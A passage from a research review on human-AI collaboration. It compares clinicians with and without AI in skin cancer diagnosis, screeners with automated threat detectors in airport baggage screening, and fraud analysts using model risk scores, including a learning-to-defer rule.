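The last group, which includes general practitioners (GPs), nurse practitioners and medical students, gained the most. With AI, they did about as well as dermatologists working without it. Comparisons between the groups are rough because each figure comes from only four to seven studies and not every study tested every group.

Krakowski and colleagues did not pool results for the AI alone, so their analysis shows that clinicians do better with AI than without it, but cannot show whether they also do better than the AI alone. AI often outperforms clinicians in this kind of test. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* found that AI did better than clinicians in 19 of 31 studies that used dermatoscope images, about as well in nine and worse than specialists in three.

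### Teams against the AI alone

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) is the largest of the four studies with all three arms. In it, 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, chose between seven diagnoses. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave 41 clinicians the same task with a newer AI called PanDerm. In the other two studies, participants decided only whether a lesion was a melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020) tested 12 dermatologists, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested 116 clinicians.

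| Study | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues | 63.6% | 77.0% | 77.7% |
| Maron and colleagues | 65.0% | 73.6% | 81.9% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 66.2% | 72.3% | 81% |
| Yan and colleagues | 69% | 80% | 81% |

All four studies found augmentation without synergy, meaning that clinicians did better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. Clinicians with AI nearly matched the AI in the first and last rows, and scored eight or nine points below it in the other two.

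Yan and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 37 readers diagnosed 128 skin conditions from ordinary photographs. Three dermatologists scored each diagnosis from 1 to 4. The readers averaged 2.83 without AI and 3.08 with it, while PanDerm alone averaged 3.6. Yan and colleagues suggest that the clinicians struck a balance by following the AI's recommendations selectively and keeping their autonomy. That selectivity may be desirable for other reasons, but in this experiment it made the diagnoses less accurate than the AI's own.

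In Tschandl's study, pooled answers from many people combined with AI outperformed the AI alone, but one person with AI only matched it. On the images used for the group comparison, a single person averaged 64.8%, the pooled answers scored 73.7%, and the AI scored 76.9%. Combining the pooled answers with the AI's probabilities gave 81.0%. This is synergy, and it suggests that people and AI make different mistakes, but few clinics could ask a crowd of experts about every mole. Other writers often cite the study as proof of synergy. The 2026 commentary *Man, Machine, or Both?* reports that collaboration outperformed either partner alone, as does the study's abstract, but that claim rests on the group result.

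### How 12 dermatologists handled disagreements

Maron's study shows where a human-AI team can lose accuracy. Each dermatologist first diagnosed 100 images without AI. They later saw the same images with their own earlier answers, the AI's answers and the AI's confidence in each answer.

| Who was right at first | Share of images | What the dermatologists then did |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 55% | Kept the right answer |
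| Only the AI | 27% | Switched to the right answer in 46% of cases |
| Only the dermatologist | 10% | Switched to the wrong answer in 39% of cases |
| Neither | 8% | Almost always kept the wrong answer |

The 39% figure is a striking example of automation bias, but that bias lost the team only about 4 correct answers per 100 images. The dermatologists lost far more by keeping their own wrong answers when the AI was right. Per 100 images, they made about 15 of these harmful overrides and about 6 helpful ones, which accounts for the gap between the team and the AI alone.

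The dermatologists rejected 61% of the AI's wrong answers and 54% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.1. To match the AI, they would have needed a ratio of about 2.7.

When the dermatologists disagreed with the AI, their own confidence barely indicated whether they were right. Before seeing the AI's answer, they were on average 63% confident in the cases they got right and 61% confident in those they got wrong. The AI's confidence was much more informative, averaging 65% when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. The dermatologists could see this figure but made limited use of it. Overriding the AI mainly when its confidence was low would probably have worked better, although Maron and colleagues did not test such a rule.

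Feedback may have helped the dermatologists, who received their results halfway through the AI-supported part. In the second half, they corrected 52% of their errors on cases the AI got right, up from 39% in the first half. But the overall improvement in sensitivity and specificity was not statistically significant.

### Experience when the AI is right and when it is wrong

In Yan's seven-diagnosis study, accuracy rose by 17 points among the least competent clinicians, 12 among the middle group and 6 among the most competent. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the researchers measured competence with introductory exercises before the main test.

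The chest X-ray experiment showed no such pattern, perhaps because all its participants were radiologists, while the skin cancer studies included people with little training in dermatology. Even in Tschandl's study, the link between experience and gain was weak (a correlation of −0.18), so experience poorly predicts how much any one clinician will benefit.

Novices gain more partly because they start from lower accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a clinician who is right 55% of the time could gain 25 percentage points by accepting every answer, while an expert who is right 75% of the time could gain only 5. To gain more than that, the expert has to recognise the AI's mistakes.

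Experts also need advice less in many cases. In Tschandl's study, they gained 13 points on images where they were unsure of their first diagnosis and nothing where they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it. That rule suits people whose confidence is a good sign that they are right, which was not true of Maron's dermatologists.

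To test the effect of wrong advice, Tschandl and colleagues took images that the AI had diagnosed correctly and moved its highest probability to a random wrong diagnosis. The 155 participants had a median gain of 9.5% with the AI's genuine advice and a median loss of 6.3% with the faulty advice. Groups at every level of experience did worse with the faulty advice than with no advice.

The least experienced participants are more exposed to such errors because they follow the AI more readily. In the main experiment, they changed 26% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's probabilities, compared with 15% for experts. They tended to accept contradictory advice even when they had been confident, whereas confident experts switched in only about 30% of disagreements. Novices gain a lot from following the AI when it is right, but those who cannot judge the lesion well have little basis for deciding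 which advice to reject. Very experienced radiologists reading mammograms also resisted wrong prompts better than their juniors, though far from perfectly.

Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, tested 50 GPs, three-quarters of whom had less than five years' experience. The GPs diagnosed ten lesions before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI, which was right about eight and wrong about two.

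| Lesions | Correct diagnoses before advice | Correct diagnoses after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Five everyday cases, AI right | 73.6% | 86.8% |
| Three uncertain cases, AI right | 37.5% | 54% |
| Two cases, AI wrong | 46% | 22% |

Only five of the GPs (10%) were classed as able to reject the wrong diagnoses, based on an index that combined their answers to both cases. GPs who regularly used a dermatoscope did better, which suggests that knowledge of the subject may help doctors resist wrong advice. General trust in new medical technology made no clear difference. This was a small pilot, and with so few GPs in the resistant group, it cannot establish what makes a GP resistant.

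Across all ten lesions, the GPs diagnosed about 57% correctly before the advice and 64% after it, while the fictitious AI was right on 80%. If correct advice kept helping and wrong advice kept hurting at the same rates, the AI would have to be wrong on more than about 37% of lesions before the advice made the GPs less accurate overall. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equal, and sending a patient with melanoma home is much worse than referring one with a harmless mole.

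An AI can reach such error rates outside the conditions it was trained for. When Tschandl and colleagues tested their AI on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin, including types of lesion missing from its training data, its accuracy dropped from 76.2% to 53.9%. It still flagged 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer, so it could still help decide who should see a doctor, but its exact diagnoses would have been unreliable.

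### Whether explanations help

Explanations of the AI's output might help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Tschandl and colleagues compared three ways of presenting the same AI's output. A list of probabilities for all seven diagnoses raised accuracy, but a single probability that the lesion was malignant did not, probably because it did not match the task. Showing similar images with known diagnoses also failed to raise accuracy. Participants took more than three times as long with these images as with the probabilities, and opened fewer of them as the study went on.

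In a 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues built an AI that gave more specific explanations. It named features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma, such as black dots near the edge of a lesion, and outlined them on the image. Clinicians scored 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 73.2% when they also saw the explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12%, and their trust in the AI's diagnoses rose by 18%.

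Trusting the AI more helps only when it is right. The clinicians agreed with 63% of the AI's wrong diagnoses without explanations and 68% with them, though this increase could be due to chance. Assuming the AI was right on 81% of the images they saw, they agreed with about 80% of its right diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them. The explanations seem to have made clinicians a little more willing to agree with the AI in general, but no better at spotting its mistakes.

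A later study did find a gain in accuracy from explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images. The dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation added. They may have found the explanations easier to use this time because the AI showed only its highest-confidence explanation and they did not also have to rate their confidence and trust.

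But the dermatologists always saw the explanations on their second pass through the same 16 images, so part of the gain may come from seeing the images twice, though the researchers argue that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. The gain is also small, at less than half an image per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. The AI scored 86.5% on the larger set from which the images came, so the dermatologists probably still scored lower than the AI. This fits the pooled finding that explanations can help people use AI without helping them outperform it.

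The eye tracking suggests that dermatologists were not simply copying the AI. They fixed on points on the screen an average of 14 times per image when they agreed with its diagnosis and 20 times when they disagreed. Disagreement seems to prompt a closer look, which doesn't help much when the dermatologist and the AI make the same mistake.

Explanations may be more useful for teaching. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their AI gave unusual weight to the surrounding skin when it diagnosed actinic keratoses, rough patches caused by sun damage that can turn into cancer. After they taught 189 medical students to look for sun damage around the lesion, the students' accuracy on these patches rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. This kind of teaching improves how well people diagnose without AI, so they don't have to decide in each case whether to trust it.

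### From selected images to clinics

Reader studies differ from clinical practice. *Man, Machine, or Both?* points out that the studies use lesions already selected, cropped and confirmed. Public image collections also contain too few images of dark skin, on which diagnostic accuracy has been lower. Participants often lack the patient's history and cannot examine the rest of the skin, which may make clinicians look worse than they are in practice.

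Cancer is also far more common in the experiments than in practice. Half of the lesions in Maron's study were melanomas, and the dermatologists knew it. Micocci and colleagues report that melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer that can spread, made up only 6.5% of urgent skin cancer referrals in the NHS in 2019/20. At the pooled sensitivity and specificity of clinicians using AI, about 85% of the lesions they call cancer would be cancer if half of all the lesions were, but only about 29% would be at a prevalence of 6.5%.

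Planted errors also differ from real ones. Tschandl's faulty AI misdiagnosed images it had originally diagnosed correctly, and it gave the wrong diagnosis the high probability it had first given the right one. Maron's AI was usually much less confident when it made a genuine mistake. Planted errors may therefore exaggerate how easily people follow wrong advice, because they come without the warning of low confidence. But the images may also be easier than those on which an AI really fails, which would make the errors easier to catch.

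In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that an AI called DERM assessed at an NHS hospital department in north-west England. If DERM classified a lesion as harmless enough to discharge the patient, a dermatologist checked the images remotely. Most other patients went straight to an in-person appointment with a dermatologist.

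Among the biopsied lesions, DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 21%, compared with 88.5% and 61% for the dermatologists. The dermatologists could see DERM's classification as well as the patient, so their results are closer to those of a team than of a human alone. Their sensitivity was based only on the diagnosis they listed first, and they were worried enough to order a biopsy in every case, so the lower figure does not mean that they missed these cancers. DERM's specificity is lower in this sample than it would be across all patients, because few of the lesions it cleared were biopsied.

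The remote checks give a better idea of what a person adds. The dermatologists reviewed 311 lesions for which DERM had given a diagnosis and sent 80 of them to the clinic. Four of the 80 were cancers that DERM had judged benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. That is 19 other referrals for each cancer found, which many patients would probably accept. Nobody biopsied the 231 lesions that the reviewers discharged, so the study cannot show how many cancers both DERM and the reviewers missed. The reviewers could raise sensitivity because they were checking lesions the AI had cleared, whereas a person who only approves or rejects an AI's proposed targets cannot add targets the AI missed.

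Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. The four cancers they describe support this, although the study did not follow a comparable group of patients whom DERM discharged without human review.

Evidence from other clinics is still limited. Only four of the 12 studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed took place in clinical settings. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) found that AI and dermatologists performed about equally well across 11 prospective studies with more than 2,500 participants, though many of the studies were at high risk of bias. If that is right, the AI's lead in reader studies is partly due to the artificial conditions of those studies, and synergy may be easier to achieve in a clinic, where neither the AI nor the dermatologist is clearly better.

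## Rare threats and automated detection in airport baggage screening

Skin cancer is much rarer in clinics than in most experiments on diagnosing it, and bombs in airport baggage are far rarer than that. People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, and because bombs are so rare, nearly every alarm from an automated detector is false. In experiments, professional screeners working with a detector found more ordinary bombs than the detector alone, but fewer of the bombs that screeners find hard to recognise.

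### Why people miss rare things

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether each might contain a prohibited item. If a screener suspects one, a colleague usually tests the bag for traces of explosives or searches it by hand, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how well people find targets in images when targets become rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives their main result: people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

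Trained screeners also miss threats more often when threats are rare. Wolfe and colleagues later gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Guns, knives and bombs were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners were better at finding them in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

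People miss targets more often when targets are rare, mainly because they become less willing to report seeing one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain that an earlier meta-analysis found a shift in this willingness rather than a loss of ability to tell targets from other objects. People may also stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rare.

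Saying "no" more often is tempting because it can greatly reduce a screener's total mistakes when threats are rare, even though more threats get through. Suppose, as an invented example, that a screener checks 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain threats. The screener catches 93% of the threats and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless bags, which makes 7 misses and 1,980 false alarms. Under the standard statistical model of detection, an equally skilled screener who is more reluctant to raise an alarm could catch 70% of the threats and wrongly flag only 3.6% of the harmless bags. False alarms would fall to about 356, but misses would rise more than fourfold, to 30.

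Feedback can strengthen the effect, because people who are told after every image whether they were right mostly learn that "no" was correct. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting road hazards in which the effect appeared only with feedback. Since screeners rarely find out what was in the bags they passed, laboratory experiments with constant feedback may overstate the problem at airports. The screeners in Wolfe's study did worse on the low-prevalence sets even without feedback. But they did get feedback on the high-prevalence set, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference.

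### Fictional threats in real bags

Many airports try to counter the low-prevalence effect with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of threats into scans of passengers' bags. Screeners learn whether they caught each fictional threat, and the airport can measure their performance. In the UK, threat image projection is a regulated part of cabin baggage screening, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

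CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) estimates that threat image projection raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2–4%, and that simulated explosives, including those in covert tests, appear in about 1–2%. CASRA, the Zurich research centre that publishes this newsletter, also sells training software for screeners.

The evidence that threat image projection keeps screeners alert is mostly indirect. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The screeners who did better after the high-prevalence set had received such a burst. But threat image projection spaces its targets out, and 2–4% is still a low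 prevalence by the standards of these experiments.

Raising the overall number of threats may also do little to help screeners find unusual ones. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If real screeners behave similarly, seeing fictional guns and familiar bombs might not prepare them for a new kind of device. Breast screening offers another reason for caution, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each exam.

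Threat image projection is easier to defend as a measuring tool, because the airport knows which images contain a fictional threat. EU rules limit screeners to about 20 minutes of continuous screening before a break, partly on the assumption that their attention fades. *Session Duration of the X-Ray Screening Task Up for Debate* (Buser and Sterchi, 2018) reports a 2% drop in detection, followed by a faster decline as a shift went on.

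### What rarity does to alarms

Fatigue and reluctance to raise an alarm don't affect a detector, but its alarms are still hard to use when threats are rare. Suppose one million bags pass through a checkpoint and 100 contain a threat. The detector flags 90% of the bags that contain a threat (its sensitivity) and 10% of the harmless bags (its false alarm rate).

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
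| 100 bags with a threat | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 harmless bags | 99,990 | 899,910 |

Only 90 of the 100,080 alarms are real, fewer than one in a thousand. A screener who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.9% of the time and let all 90 threats through. That would count as 99,990 helpful overrides and 90 harmful ones, so counting overrides is a very poor guide to a screener's performance when threats are this rare.

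Suppose a more careful screener confirms 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones. Colleagues then have to search 10,080 bags instead of 100,080. Only 81 of the 10,080, less than 1%, contain a threat, and the screener has dismissed 9 threats that the detector found. The screener is useful if the airport cannot search all 100,080 bags, but makes security worse if it can.

People who get many false alarms tend to ignore later alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Many false alarms also contribute to alert overload among fraud and computer security analysts.

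### Whether the screener can add or cancel

Airports use detectors in several ways. With on-screen alarm resolution, the detector draws a frame around a suspicious area, and the screener decides whether the bag needs a search. Other systems label the whole bag, for example as "Danger" or "Safe", and the screener can accept or reject the label. With an automated decision, every bag that triggers an alarm is searched, while screeners still inspect the images for weapons and for bombs that the detector missed. In alarm-only screening, which is usual for hold baggage, screeners see only the bags that triggered an alarm, and the rest pass automatically.

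These arrangements differ in what the screener can change. In on-screen resolution, the screener can cancel the detector's alarms and add threats it missed. With an automated decision, the screener can only add missed threats, and in alarm-only screening, they can only cancel alarms.

Data in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* show how much this can matter. An expert checked the decisions that security inspectors and a detection model had made on 33,819 images, about a quarter of which contained contraband. The first two rows below come from the resulting counts, and the last two apply simple rules to them.

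| Who decides | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 90% | 5% |
| Model alone | 96% | 20% |
| Reject the bag if either would | 100% | 23% |
| Reject the bag only if both would | 86% | 2% |

Letting inspectors add to the model's alarms would have caught all the contraband, with a few more false alarms. If inspectors could only cancel alarms, they would have removed most of the false ones but also a tenth of the correct ones. The 100% detection rate is probably too high, because it relies on a single expert, who found no contraband that both the inspectors and the model had missed.

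### Experiments with professional screeners

A Swiss research group has tested screeners with simulated explosives detectors in several experiments. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared on-screen resolution, automated decisions and unaided screening at two international airports. Automated decisions led to the best detection, with slightly more false alarms. Experienced screeners already recognised complete bombs well and improved with automation only on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and can look like harmless organic material. Screeners with less than a year's experience improved on both.

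In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 screeners on-screen alarms from one of three detectors. The third represented a good detector that an airport switches on for only a quarter of bags. CASRA reports the results.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Alarms that were real | Alarms that screeners accepted |
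|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Used on a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners accepted about the same share of alarms as were real. A perfect screener would too, but these screeners accepted some false alarms and dismissed many real ones. With the first detector, they ignored about half of the correct alarms for bare explosives, so the team found fewer of these explosives than the detector alone.

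By contrast, teams found 79% to 88% of complete bombs, far more than the second and third detectors found alone. Screeners also dismissed most of the first detector's false alarms, so teams using it flagged about as many harmless bags as the other teams did.

The detectors' alarms were much more likely to be correct in this experiment than they would be at an airport. If explosives appeared in 1–2% of images, as they do with fictional threats and covert tests, only about 4–8% of the first detector's alarms would be correct. CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every bag that triggers an alarm for a search when that share is below 50%, as it nearly always would be at an airport.

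### The same detector with easy and hard bombs

In their next experiment, reported in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) made the task harder by hiding bombs in laptops and other electrical devices. One group of screeners saw the devices in separate trays and had no detector to help them. A second group saw them in separate trays with a detector's help, and a third saw them inside packed bags, also with a detector's help. The detector had a sensitivity of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%.

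When the devices were in trays, screeners with the detector found more bombs than those without it, which is augmentation. But both teams found fewer bombs than the detector alone did. The table converts two rates into numbers per 1,000 bombs: how often screeners accepted correct alarms, and how often they noticed bombs the detector missed.

| | Found by the detector | Correct alarms dismissed | Missed bombs added | Found by the team |
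|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices in trays | 750 | 315 | 100 | 535 |
| Devices in packed bags | 750 | 405 | 45 | 390 |

Screeners both ignored correct alarms (under-reliance) and missed bombs when the detector gave no alarm (automation bias). Both errors were more common with packed bags. Screeners' trust in the detector, measured by a questionnaire, was not significantly related to how often they followed it, so raising trust might not have helped much.

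If every bag that triggered an alarm had been searched, and screeners had noticed the same number of bombs the detector missed, the teams would have found 850 bombs in trays and 795 in packed bags, both better results than the detector alone. The share of harmless items searched would also have risen, from roughly 9% to 18% for trays and from 4% to 13% for packed bags. CASRA calls a 20% search rate impractical, but cites simulations suggesting that airports could search about 5% of bags without extra staff. Automated decisions are therefore much more attractive with newer detectors that use computed tomography (CT), a 3D form of X-ray imaging, because these may bring the false alarm rate below 5%.

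In another experiment, screeners using a detector with the same 75% sensitivity did better than the detector alone. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 screeners on more recognisable bombs. With the detector, the screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, and their false alarm rate was no higher than the detector's 7%. To reach 90%, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the detector missed, even if they accepted every correct alarm.

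The difference fits the explanation Vaccaro and colleagues suggested for their meta-analysis results, that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. Screeners can recognise a typical bomb by its parts, but a laptop conceals the parts of a bomb inside it. Prevalence may also have contributed, because bombs appeared in 12% of images in the 2025 experiment and only 4% in the 2022 one. Neither experiment had screeners do exactly the same task with and without the detector at both levels of difficulty, so the comparison between the experiments is rough.

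In the 2025 experiment, the detector sometimes marked a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or a knife elsewhere. Screeners who saw these misplaced alarms detected knives about 8 percentage points less often, probably because the alarm distracted them or led them to stop searching early. The bomb results do not capture this effect. Automating the decision would prevent some of these misses, because the alarm alone would send the bag to a colleague to search.

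### When the detector improves

A person adds less when the detector is more accurate. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had students check simulated subway baggage with a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The scores below use d′, which measures how well someone separates threats from harmless bags, regardless of how readily they raise an alarm. A score of zero is no better than guessing.

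| Detector accuracy | Detector alone | Team, with "Danger" or "Safe" messages |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | About 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.68 | About 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.56 | About 2.8 |

The team's advantage shrank from about 70% to 11%. When the most accurate detector also used the less certain messages "Warning" and "Possible safe", the team scored 1.87, well below the detector alone. The extra information about the detector's confidence seems to have encouraged people to overrule it when they should not have.

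These results are tentative, because each accuracy level had only six students. Zhou also excluded a participant who was less accurate than the detector, assuming he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. Excluding people for doing worse than the detector makes the teams look better.

### Letting bags pass without a human check

Airports are starting to use automated detection for more than explosives. The European Commission (2023) amended its aviation security rules to cover software that detects prohibited items such as guns and knives. The Netherlands approved Smiths Detection's algorithm in October 2024 (Bielby, 2024, *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm*). Frankfurt Airport began deploying such software in January 2026 (Bielby, 2026, *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints*), but staff there still make the final decisions (Airport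 Industry-News, *Fraport deploys AI item detection systems at Frankfurt Airport*).

In April 2026, Smiths Detection (2026) announced that its software had met the European performance standard for use with one of its CT scanners. According to Bielby (2026), the certification also covers alarm-only screening of cabin bags. Airports could let bags that raise no alarm through without a person seeing the image.

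Alarm-only screening would let screeners spend more time on suspicious bags, and threats would be more common among the images they see. In the million-bag example, prevalence would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,100. But nobody would look at the 10 threats that the detector missed. Screeners in the 2025 experiment found most of the bombs that the detector missed, whereas those checking packed bags for bombs in electronic devices found only 18%. The loss from removing human checks therefore depends on what the detector misses and whether people would recognise it.

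Detectors and people may well struggle with some of the same threats. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* explains that guns and knives have fairly consistent shapes, while homemade bombs vary widely and can look like ordinary electronics. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reports that an assessment of automated weapons detection published in February 2026 found that a shortage of training data was slowing progress and that clearer performance and testing standards were needed.

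Better images can help with the alarms that people still review. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) describes an experiment in which 51 hold baggage screeners examined 256 images, half of which contained a bomb. Screeners who could rotate and slice a 3D image found more bombs than those who saw the same bags from two fixed angles, with no significant difference in false alarms. The 3D images helped most with cluttered bags, although harmless cluttered bags also took longer to check. The screeners had never used 3D images at work, so practice might improve their results.

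## Alert review in fraud detection and security operations centers

Banks, online shops and computer security teams use a model to score how suspicious every payment or network event is, and analysts review only those above a threshold. Airports will be working in much the same way if they let bags that raise no alarm through without a human check. Most breast screening programmes still have a radiologist read every exam, but fraud and security teams have far too many cases for that, so the model decides most of them alone.

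Analysts can therefore improve on the machine only in the cases it passes to them. Experiments with real fraud analysts found that seeing a model's score made them faster, but did not measure how well the model would have done alone on the same cases. Other studies tested the model alone, but their analysts were simulated.

### From a score to a decision

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) describe how a large online merchant screens orders for fraud. A model gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves orders that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines the riskiest 3.2%. Analysts review the orders in between, along with some others that the merchant's rules select. They check details such as the addresses, items and card history,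 then approve the order, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

Analysts have to be fast as well as accurate, especially at busy times such as Black Friday. With instant payments, even a correct decision comes too late if the money can no longer be stopped. Little public data exists on how analysts cope with these limits. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes a median review time of six minutes because its developers found no public source for the real figure.

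A security operations centre (SOC) does similar work for an organisation's computers and networks. Detection tools raise alerts about possible attacks, and junior analysts close the ones they judge harmless and escalate the rest.

### Experiments with fraud analysts

Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, tested whether its model's scores helped the people who used them (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021, *How can I choose an explainer?*). Three professional analysts reviewed orders from the uncertain middle band. The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation listing the six features that had influenced the score most.

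Amarasinghe and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai later repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using orders the analysts had not seen. They restored the real fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts escalate orders, and used 500 orders in each condition instead of 200 or 300. They also added fake explanations, which listed random or irrelevant features.

The researchers' main measure was "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned. After consulting the analysts, they assumed that approving a fraudulent order costs the merchant three times the order's value, and that declining a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value on average, because the customer may pay another way.

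| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per order | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds per order | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 | 9.7–11.6% |
| Data, score and fake explanation | Not tested | Not tested | 81.2–82.7% | 56.3–62.2 | 9.0–9.7% |

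In 2021, the score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy fell to no better than chance. In 2022, it made them both faster and more accurate. The researchers changed several things between the two years, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Analysts who expect fraud to be fairly uncommon may have done badly on a sample where half the orders were fraudulent. The 2021 drop in accuracy was also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual.

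The gain in accuracy in 2022 saved the merchant little or no money, and the difference in revenue lost was not statistically significant. The score reduced the share of legitimate orders that analysts declined from 18.7% to 12%, but analysts still caught only about half of the fraud, and missing fraud costs more than declining a legitimate order.

About 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order came from fewer escalations. The share of orders escalated fell from 5.9% to 2.2% when analysts saw the score, and the researchers added ten minutes for each escalated order.

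Real explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and fake ones did about as well. But the real explanations made the analysts more confident, raising the share of decisions they felt sure of from 24% with the score alone to as much as 36%. Clinicians also became more confident when an AI explained its melanoma diagnoses. There were only three analysts, and the order of the conditions was fixed, so practice may have affected these comparisons.

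Because 15% of the orders were fraudulent, approving every order would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, approving every order would have lost about 13% of the revenue, more than the analysts lost.

A fairer comparison would be with the model alone, declining every order in the middle band that scored above some threshold. The researchers had the scores and the fraud labels, so they could have calculated how much revenue this would lose, but none of their seven conditions tested the model alone. The 2022 experiment therefore shows augmentation in speed and accuracy, but neither experiment can show synergy.

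### Learning to defer

The merchant's system sends people the cases the model is unsure about. That makes sense only if people are better than the model at those cases, and some cases are hard for everyone. A method called learning to defer also estimates how likely the analyst is to be right. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, credit it to Madras and colleagues (2018).

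Write *h(x)* for the model's answer to case *x*, *m<sub>j</sub>(x)* for the answer of analyst *j*, and *y* for the truth. To make as few errors as possible, the system should follow this rule:

- Let the model decide if P(*h(x)* = *y* | *x*) > P(*m<sub>j</sub>(x)* = *y* | *x*) for every analyst *j*.
- Otherwise, send the case to the analyst with the highest P(*m<sub>j</sub>(x)* = *y* | *x*).

P(… | *x*) is the probability of a right answer given *x*, what the system knows about the case. An invented example with one analyst shows how the rule works.

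| Case | Chance the model is right | Chance the analyst is right | Gain from sending it to the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 90% | −8 points |
| B | 55% | 60% | +5 points |
| C | 65% | 90% | +25 points |

Under the rule, the model decides case A and the analyst decides B and C, for an expected 2.48 correct answers out of 3, compared with 2.18 for the model alone. If the analyst has time for only one case, it should be C, for an expected 2.43. If cases were instead selected by the model's confidence, the analyst would get B, where the model is least confident, and the expected total would be only 2.23.

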